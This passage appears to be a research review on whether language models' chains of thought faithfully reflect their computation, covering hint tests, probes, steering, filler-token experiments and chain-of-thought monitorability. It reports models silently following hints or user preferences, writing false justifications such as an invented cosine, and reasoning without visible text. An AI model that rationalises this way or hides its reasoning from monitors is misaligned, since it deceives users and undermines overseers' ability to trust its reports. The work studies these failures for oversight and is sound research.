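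Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. These figures are rough because some of the search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", can appear for other reasons.

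In the newest of these measurements, Gema, Rajani and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2 (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026). They replaced the suggested answer with evidence of what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, the user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives signs that the user is liberal or conservative. These signs appear in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

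The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought explicitly included a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by 7 points at most. This matters for AI agents because they get much of their information from tools.

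Gema and colleagues also calculate how often an answer follows the preference without a stated decision:

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and 80 per cent of those state the decision, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. In the experiment, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the preference. Each scenario appears once with each preference, so a model that always took the same side would match the preference half the time by accident. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence, but some of the "unstated" decisions may still never have happened.

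### Three ways to arrive at 0.8

A paired-prompt test can show that a hint changed the answer and that the model's text didn't mention it, but not what the model did between reading the hint and answering. Attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to one another, can show some of this. Lindsey and colleagues used them to compare three maths problems for which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote similar-looking working.

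In the first problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph contained features for that calculation, so the written step matched what the model had done. In the second problem, the model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it had no practical way to calculate. It wrote down a value anyway, but the graph showed no calculation of it, so the value was a guess.

In the third problem, the model again needed a cosine, but this time the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would give 4, and it wrote 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4, but in its written answer it presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine and then calculated 4 from it.

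The case is easy to misdescribe. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Barez and colleagues wrote that the intermediate steps had little causal effect on the answer. The November 2026 version instead says that the model produced 0.8 so that the answer would be 4. On that description, the model could still have used the written 0.8 when it printed 4. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 does give 4, but the written steps are false about where the 0.8 came from.

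The three graphs, all from one small model, show that similar text can come from different processes, but not how common each process is.

### Detecting the influence of a hint from activations

Attribution graphs take too much work to use on thousands of answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tried probes instead. Their study, from the University of California San Diego, covers three small open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They used questions from four datasets on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense, and hinted at every option in turn. They sorted the results into three groups:

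| Group | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another answer | The hinted answer |
| Aligned | The hinted answer | The hinted answer |
| Resistant | Another answer | The same other answer |

Someone who sees only the hinted run can recognise a resistant case, because the model did not follow the hint. Motivated and aligned cases are harder to tell apart, because the answer matches the hint in both. The researchers trained probes on the residual stream to separate these two. They gave the same task to GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, along with the prompt, the full chain of thought and the answer. For the professor-style and metadata hints, they first removed every chain that contained an obvious word such as "expert" or "hint".

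Probes that read the activations before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the full text. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama. In a harder version of the early test, the probes had to distinguish motivated cases from aligned and resistant ones combined, and their AUC was 65 to 82 per cent. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

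Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option from the model's activations. At one middle layer of Qwen, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (25 per cent) in the middle, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The probes also succeeded when the model had not followed the hint, so the activations encoded the hint whether or not it determined the answer.

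Even the probes for motivated cases may have detected something simpler than a plan to rationalise. The hint matches the answer the model would have given anyway in aligned cases, but not in motivated ones. If the models usually get the questions right without help, most aligned hints are correct and most motivated ones are wrong. A probe could then do well by detecting whether the hinted answer looks right. The researchers say they don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour. The comparison with GPT-5 nano is also uneven, because they trained the probes for this task but gave GPT-5 nano only instructions.

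In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues at King's College London and Nanyang Technological University published a detector called VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They feed an open model pairs of chains of thought that answer the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. They divide each chain into five stages and find the average difference between the two sets of activations at each layer and stage. They then use the J-lens, which ranks the words an activation disposes a model to say, to identify words associated with the faithful side, such as "provided", "statement" and "assess". To judge a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly its activations point towards these words, where they do so and how this changes, and passes the measurements to a simple classifier.

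The researchers tested VERITAS on five collections of labelled chains. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. In BonaFide, the collection built around hints, 87.5 per cent of the 1,016 chains are unfaithful. A detector that labelled every chain unfaithful would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent.

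| Model that read the chains | VERITAS, average | Best other method, average | VERITAS on BonaFide | VERITAS on biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 65.5% | 85.2% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 64.4% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The other methods included ordinary probes, tests that cut the reasoning short, and language models acting as judges. VERITAS beat the judges by a wide margin, but the judges were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. BonaFide's labels depend on whether the text discloses the hint, and a stronger judge might well have noticed whether it did. An ordinary probe with Qwen3 reached 81.9 per cent on BonaFide, so the J-lens features added only about 3 points there.

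Other models wrote most of the chains in these collections. Qwen3 and Llama only processed the finished text, so the activations came from them rather than from the models that produced the answers. VERITAS can therefore detect that a chain resembles ones people labelled unfaithful, but it can't show what the original model computed when it wrote the chain.

### Is a chain of thought unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

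Experiments consistently show that hints often change a model's answer without being mentioned in its chain of thought. Researchers disagree about what this implies for the rest of the chain of thought. Barez and colleagues argue that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, and they mostly argue against sufficiency. They say a faithful explanation must meet four conditions: its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, the text discloses every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. A chain of thought that omits a decisive hint fails at least the third condition.

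They worry about methods and safety arguments that rely on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. They collected 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and had GPT-4o classify excerpts from them. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, a central method or safety argument relied on the chain of thought in this way. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating an omission as proof of unfaithfulness, because a model computes many things in parallel and any readable text can include only some of them. They ran the hint test on three small open models, and it classed at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then examined those chains using other methods.

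They replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, it had depended on the chain. The answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the "unfaithful" chains in many settings, and for as many as 60 per cent in one. They also trained the models to unlearn single steps of the reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

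Next, they generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would acknowledge the hint. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those acknowledged the hint, that chance is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With a professor's hint and k = 16, Gemma 3 4B came close to 90 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with k as a sign that many single chains are incomplete, because the model can mention the hint and does so on some attempts.

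Finding more acknowledgements over repeated attempts is weak evidence about any one chain. If a model acknowledges the hint in 10 per cent of its responses, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 attempts is about 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. That chance rises with the number of attempts for any model that sometimes mentions the hint, whatever the reason it usually doesn't. The experiment also varied the number of attempts and not the length of each chain, so it doesn't support the paper's suggestion that tight token limits cause much of the problem. The difference between hints is more informative. For the small models, extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, which suggests that they almost never mention such hints.

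Their best evidence comes from mixing prompts and chains. Let x be the question and x_h the question with a hint, and let c and c_h be the chains that the model writes in response to each. If p is the probability that the model then gives the hinted answer, the hint has two effects:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose p is 10 per cent with the original question and chain. Adding the hint to the question but keeping the original chain raises p to 30 per cent, a direct effect of 20 points. Using the original question with the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint raises p to 50 per cent, an indirect effect of 40 points. In this example, the hint affects p mainly through the chain, even if the chain never mentions it.

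With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every dataset, using only chains that did not acknowledge the hint. These chains therefore helped determine the answer. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for metadata tags, which give the answer away, and usually smaller for black squares. The model they used to spot acknowledgements was unreliable, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. They report that their conclusions held when they repeated the two tests of dependence using only chains that contained no words from the hint.

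An indirect effect shows that the model used the text, but not that the text is true. The false cosine could have an indirect effect, because anyone who reads that the cosine is 0.8 and multiplies by 5 will get 4. An invented argument for option B can also push a model towards B. Zaman and Srivastava have good grounds to reject the inference that written reasoning is irrelevant to the answer if it doesn't mention the hint, but their results don't establish that the stated reasons are the real ones.

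A chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. Suppose a model switches to B after a professor's hint and gives two facts in favour of B. If those facts helped to change the answer, the chain is incomplete because it leaves out the hint. If the model writes that it looked up B in a textbook when it had no textbook, the chain is false. Barez and colleagues now make a similar distinction in their 2026 version, which calls rationalised hints "actively misleading" but describes unmentioned internal shortcuts as "lossy, not false". They put the sum 36 + 59 in the second group, which seems too generous, since the model claimed to have taken a step that did not appear in its graph.

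How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student who wants to learn why B is correct can check the two facts and doesn't need to know about the professor. An examiner who wants to know whether the model used a leaked answer key needs the omitted information. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test usefully measures whether models report a known influence, and both papers recommend combining chains of thought with other checks. A chain of thought that reports using the key is valuable evidence for the examiner, but the lack of any mention is not evidence that the model ignored the key.

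## Answers that can be read from activations before the reasoning is written

A model can write several paragraphs comparing options A to D even though its activations already encode the option it will choose. Researchers call reasoning post hoc if the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. Hint experiments can identify something that influenced an answer, but not when the answer was fixed. To find that out, researchers try to predict the final answer from successive points in the chain of thought.

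### Three ways to predict an answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. All but one of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that built neither model. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers used three methods to predict the answer the model would eventually give, whether or not it was correct.

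The attention probe uses activations. An ordinary probe, which reads the vector at a single token, predicted only 32 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers, not much better than guessing. An attention probe combines the vectors of all the tokens so far,

pooled vector = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_t h_t,

and learns in training which tokens deserve a large weight α. It then gives a probability for each option. Averaged over all points in the chain, the best attention probe predicted 88 per cent of answers to questions it had not seen.

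The probe could have been working out the answers itself, so the researchers trained another one on random labels, and it scored 28 per cent. This is a weak check, because random labels contain nothing that a probe could apply to new questions. Better evidence is that the probe is too simple to answer exam questions by itself, and that the MMLU probes also predicted 68 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's GPQA answers without further training.

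Forced answering cuts off the chain of thought, inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the start of a reply, and compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. The method goes back at least to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues.

The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given only the words the other model had written so far. It was told to infer which option that model was leaning towards without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

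### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU, the probes and forced answering did well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually. To compare the two patterns, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning and averaged the difference between the probe's rate and the monitor's. A value near zero means that each stretch of text helped both about equally. The table also includes early-stopping results from *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's own summary of the paper.

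| Model and questions | Difference in slope | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B. The size of the gap also depends on the monitor. Gemini was told that "N/A" was better than guessing too early, so a monitor instructed to guess more readily might have caught up sooner.

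On an MMLU question about what "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence in option B was above 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in B, which would be right in Python 2, rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the text turned to Python 3 syntax, and both the text and the probe switched to C. High confidence from a probe therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep that answer.

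How hard a question is depends partly on the model. When the researchers ran the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probes' average accuracy fell from 88 per cent for the original to 73 per cent for the model with 32 billion parameters and 55 per cent for the one with 1.5 billion. The smaller models seem to need more of the written reasoning to reach an answer. *Chain-of-Probe*, an earlier study, also linked the need for a chain of thought to how simple the question was.

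A model could write "wait" or "let me reconsider" without being uncertain about its answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90 per cent or more and never fell below that. These responses contained 0.020 such remarks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The remarks are therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but they also appear when the probe's confidence stays high, and their timing did not consistently match changes in its prediction.

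Boppana and colleagues call the mismatch "performative" reasoning. Goodfire adds that the word doesn't imply deception. Training rewards correct answers, and that reward doesn't require the text to state an answer as soon as the activations encode it.

The savings in the table come from stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence reaches a threshold (95 per cent for DeepSeek-R1) and using its prediction as the answer. On MMLU, two thirds of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tokens added only about 3 per cent to its accuracy. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that a model can go on reasoning after an end-of-thinking marker, so methods that stop by inserting one may save less than they appear to. *Drop the Act*, a 2026 follow-up, uses a similar probe during training to reduce the number of steps a model writes after committing to an answer.

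### The point of commitment

On problems that do need reasoning, the model often seems to settle on an answer suddenly. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence the most. In GPT-OSS-20B, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68 per cent of the reasoning tokens in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the dataset, and after 13 to 23 per cent in Gemma 4 26B.

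They conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with *Reasoning Theater*, because they left out every problem that the model could already answer correctly without a chain of thought. That removed many of the easy cases in which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

The researchers also changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they changed numbers after it. When they changed 50 per cent, it kept its answer in 27 per cent and 72 per cent of runs respectively. They describe the later text as having little or no influence, which is too strong, since changing half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison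 also favours their conclusion, because the model still had the correct earlier reasoning in the runs with errors after the boundary, but had only the corrupted part in the other runs.

### Steering the answer in advance

A model may encode an early answer in its activations without using it in its reasoning, even if the reasoning reaches the same answer. Researchers can test this by changing the encoded answer while keeping the question the same.

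Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried this on five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. None of the five was a reasoning model. The models answered yes-or-no questions in four areas, after a prompt that ended "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, before any reasoning, the researchers computed a direction

w = average h(final answer yes) − average h(final answer no)

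and used it to predict the answers to new questions. They also replaced finished chains of thought with three dots or with a misleading argument, and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B. As before, an AUC of 50 per cent means guessing.

| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by three dots | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
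|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% / 87.8% | 99.9% | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% / 88.6% | 99.6% | 0% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% / 89.0% | 95.6% | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% / 89.6% | 87.8% | 20% | 38% |

Early prediction worked worst for logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. In the sports row, the activations predicted the answer very well before the reasoning began, yet removing the reasoning changed about half of the answers in a sample of 50. Decoding an answer early therefore doesn't show that the model would give the same answer without the reasoning. The anachronism row shows that a model may follow a misleading argument it is given even when it doesn't need its own reasoning.

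Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. This often reversed the answer. Adding random vectors of the same size also reversed some answers, up to about half, as expected if a disrupted model guesses between two options. Steering along w had a greater effect for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

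When steering produced a wrong answer, the written reasoning could fail in two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer that a sports sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues use the word "confabulation" only for cases like this, where the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. In other cases, the premises were true but did not support the conclusion. One model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

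Both patterns are stronger evidence of post hoc reasoning than decoding alone. When the model invents a premise, steering along a direction that predicted the answer has changed the stated reasons to match the new answer. When the model reaches an unsupported conclusion, its answer has changed but its stated reasons still support the original one, so those reasons can't have produced the new answer.

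Each pattern has another possible explanation. Steering may have made everything seem more plausible, which led to the false premise, which then led to the answer. In that case the text would have helped produce the answer. The unsupported conclusions are harder to explain this way, but the researchers kept steering while the model wrote the answer, which may have pushed it towards "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and say that a future experiment could stop steering before the final phrase. Many of the texts were also incoherent. In a sample of 200 that GPT-5 mini classified, 47 had only invented premises, 40 had only unsupported conclusions and 108 had both.

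The method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model tested. Early activations predicted its answers well only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even on those. The causal evidence for post hoc reasoning therefore comes from small chat models answering fairly easy questions. The evidence in *Reasoning Theater* for large reasoning models comes from probes and forced answers.

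### Answers computed as the text is written

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in arithmetic. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model has to find B before A, and examples in the prompt show it how to write out each step. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position.

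Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probes were right 50.5 per cent of the time for B and 17.9 per cent for A. During the chain of thought, both rose above 97 per cent, B first and then A, each a few tokens before the number appeared in the text. Eight other models showed the same order. The probes' failure before the chain of thought is not conclusive on its own, because they read one vector at a time, and that method missed most of the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. But patching gave a similar result. Copying activations from another problem into the chain of thought changed the final answer to that problem's answer, while copying them into the original question rarely changed it.

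Kudo and colleagues point out that most of Cox's questions need only factual or common-sense knowledge, and that early prediction was also poor on his logic task, which does need several steps. The two studies' results differ mainly because they used different kinds of tasks.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used chains of lookups to test single steps more strictly in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* The prompt listed facts about made-up names, and the model followed two to six links from one name to the next, writing each name as it went. In a second run, the researchers changed one fact so that one step led to a different name. They then copied the activations for that name from the second run into the original run, at the tokens where the model had stated the step. They counted a success only if the final answer became the exact name that the changed step led to.

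For Qwen3-4B, patching succeeded in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent at random positions. Patching the fact in the prompt itself succeeded in 83 per cent, which is roughly the most the method could achieve. The model therefore used most of the steps it wrote.

Unexpectedly, a problem that is hard for a model does not always make the model depend more on its text. In these runs, all of which ended in correct answers, Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75 and 79 per cent at every length, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68.4 per cent with two links to 29.7 per cent with six.

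Rewriting the name in the text changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, more often than patching did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model depends on a step. But patching may understate it, because they replaced activations at layer 8, which left the original name available to later tokens in the layers below.

### Does the answer bypass the text?

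Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for bypasses layer by layer. They ran a model with and without a chain of thought, copied activations from the run without it into the chain's positions in the other run, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer dropped. They did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the chain. From the two drops they calculated

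CoT Mediation Index = (chain drop − control drop) / (chain drop + control drop).

Drops of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The index is zero if the control drop is larger or if both drops are tiny.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some implicit reasoning, the average score over layers was low for every model. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, whereas phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but did not have the same reasoning training, scored 0.0065. The influence of the chain was usually limited to a few layers. On school mathematics, problems with more steps tended to score higher.

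Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000, although Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that it used about three quarters of its steps. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because a model may already know the answer to a general question but cannot already know facts about made-up names. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that a low index can be misleading, because earlier layers may already have copied information from the chain to later tokens. Patching the chain's own positions after that would have no effect, even if the text had determined the answer. Their StrategyQA comparisons used only 20 prompts, so the study is better evidence that models and layers differ than that any particular model does not use its reasoning.

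### When the test changes the mechanism

Every intervention described so far assumes that the model handles an altered step the same way as a normal one. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University dispute this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in writing, for example 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relied on the text should write 641 next.

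Across five kinds of step, the model gave the altered result only 39.3 per cent of the time on average. When it had merely to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered one about half the time and wrote the original the other half. This looks like post hoc reasoning, but the researchers then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
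|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the error | 13.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |

The model often detected the change. It may therefore use its written steps in an ordinary run but get the answer from another source when a step looks wrong. In that case, the model would be ignoring the text only because of the experiment.

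To test this, Kang and colleagues altered the activations for one step at different layers. Changes in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place. Editing the text had less effect than changing the middle layers directly, even though editing the text changes those layers too. This suggests that the early layers respond to the error and alter what happens next. Kang and colleagues also report that the model's dependence on the step changed when they held its attention patterns fixed.

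Editing the text had more effect than patching in the lookup task but less in the addition task, so Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's advice to treat text-editing scores as upper limits does not hold in general. Zhao, Sun and colleagues point out that two steps may each be enough to support the answer, so altering only one can also miss a dependence.

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so the Brown objection does not affect the 88 per cent figure in *Reasoning Theater*. The objection affects only tests of whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

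### Finding the steps that matter

Resampling offers a way to measure a step's effect without putting anything unnatural into the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model before and after a step it had written and let it finish 50 times from each point. The step's importance, or advantage, is

advantage = P(original answer | text including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step).

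In one geometry problem, the model twice said, in similar sentences, that it suspected it had made an error. The first remark did not change the chance of reaching its final answer. The second led it to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised that chance from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

With thinking mode off, only 1.8 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's steps on the main test set shifted the chance by more than 10 points. Nearly all responses to competition problems contained at least one such step, but fewer responses to easier school problems did. Adding a hint to moral questions cut the share of responses with such a step from 58 to 15 per cent.

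With thinking mode on, 61 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to reach the correct answer from the first step, up from 24 per cent with it off. A high chance of reaching the answer doesn't mean that a probe can already decode it, so Du and colleagues go too far when they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. A model that reliably adds two numbers by writing out the steps has a high chance of success from the start, even if it hasn't added them yet. A necessary step can also have an advantage of zero, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway.

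The researchers also tested whether other language models could find the important steps by reading the text. Without training for the task, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. After training on labelled examples, models did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Of the steps they ranked in the top half per cent, 55 to 60 per cent were important, close to the practical limit of about 61 per cent. For correct responses, the figure was only 8 to 16 per cent, against a limit of 72 per cent. Important steps may be easier to find in wrong responses partly because they are often where the model suddenly states its answer, which a reader can spot without following the argument.

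## Reasoning that is not written down, and a training penalty on what is written

Experiments that patch or rewrite reasoning steps measure how much a model uses what it has written. Researchers can also measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, by requiring an immediate answer and counting how often it is right. Models can do a good deal this way, and newer ones can do more. This ability also affects training because if a model can follow a plan without writing it down, training may remove the plan from the text and leave the behaviour in place. In October 2026, Google published figures from a training run in which this seems to have happened.

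### Counting to 100 before answering

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 large models on prompts that began with ten solved examples. In the baseline, the answer came directly after the question. In the other condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer, both in the examples and in the new problem. For most models, the researchers inserted these numbers themselves, followed by "Answer:", so the model could not write any working. Such insertions, called filler tokens, are the same for every question and carry no information about the problem.

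The researchers used 1,000 problems for each of three tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. Most models counted the variables almost perfectly, so the comparison relies on the other two tasks.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without / with filler | Multiplication, without / with filler |
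|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% / 57.0% | 71.8% / 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% / 40.2% | 61.0% / 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% / 61.7% | 96.0% / 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% / 32.7% | 70.6% / 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% / 14.1% | 77.0% / 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% / 9.7% | 69.6% / 69.2% |

The scores without filler already measure silent reasoning. Without writing any steps, Opus 4.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 72 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.5 per cent of the time.

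Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on nested arithmetic, but this figure is the least reliable. Its API does not let customers insert text into the model's reply, so the model had to write the filler itself. The researchers warn of selection effects, meaning that the answers they scored may not be typical. Their margins of error, if calculated in the usual way, correspond to about 300 scored answers with filler and about 1,600 without.

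The benefit of filler seems to be fairly new. Baherwani and colleagues report that in 2024 Pfau and colleagues found gains only in models trained with filler, and that Goyal and colleagues got a similar result with special "pause" tokens. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that recent large models could use filler without such training. Developers can also directly train a model to reason without writing out its steps. Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps during training, and their model still solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems with no visible reasoning.

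### What the filler does

Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, and the position that produces the answer can read the results from the KV cache. However, filler does not add layers and, unlike a written step, does not carry results from late layers back to the first layer. The model can therefore do more computation in parallel, but not a longer series of sequential steps. This fits Pfau and colleagues' finding that filler helped on tasks that can be split into parallel parts.

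Baherwani and colleagues looked for such work in Qwen3-235B on the variable-counting task, where a list of animals used as filler helped a lot and the Fibonacci numbers helped little. Copying activations in layers 0 to 30 from the animal filler into a run with the Fibonacci filler recovered more than 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy. From layer 15 onwards, probes also predicted the correct answer better from the animal filler than from the Fibonacci filler. Information about the answer therefore builds up at the filler positions, although the researchers note that the model may not use everything a probe can decode.

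On multiplication without solved examples, however, the gain survived when researchers blocked the filler positions from reading the question. Those positions can't have been working on the problem, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing where the model's attention went. Filler can also reduce accuracy. Lists of words cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90 per cent to nearly zero, because the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. The gain from filler is therefore an unreliable measure of silent computation, and accuracy with neither filler nor written steps is better evidence.

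In a further experiment, the researchers used the system prompt to tell the model to print "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product met a hidden condition. When the condition was that the product is odd, filler raised Opus 4.5's success from 33.5 to 44.5 per cent, and its accuracy on the other multiplications did not fall. The model needs only the last digit of each number to check this condition, because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, though the researchers describe the task as computing a property of an answer the model has not yet produced. Filler brought no significant gain on the two harder conditions, which involve remainders after division by 3 and by 7. The experiment shows that a model can meet a second aim without any sign of the work in its text, but the aim was very simple and the prompt stated it openly.

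### Newer models

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model solves far more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models did. Like the baseline scores above, this result measures ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same ability in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the hardest mathematics problems the model can manage without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog analysis that quotes the system card at length, gives a figure of about 30 minutes. Its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. AISI cautioned that it had little time for the work and that some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate.

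OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a different question: whether someone reading the record could detect misbehaviour. The company calls this monitorability. A second language model acts as the monitor, and the score is its recall,

recall = misbehaving runs the monitor flags ÷ all misbehaving runs.

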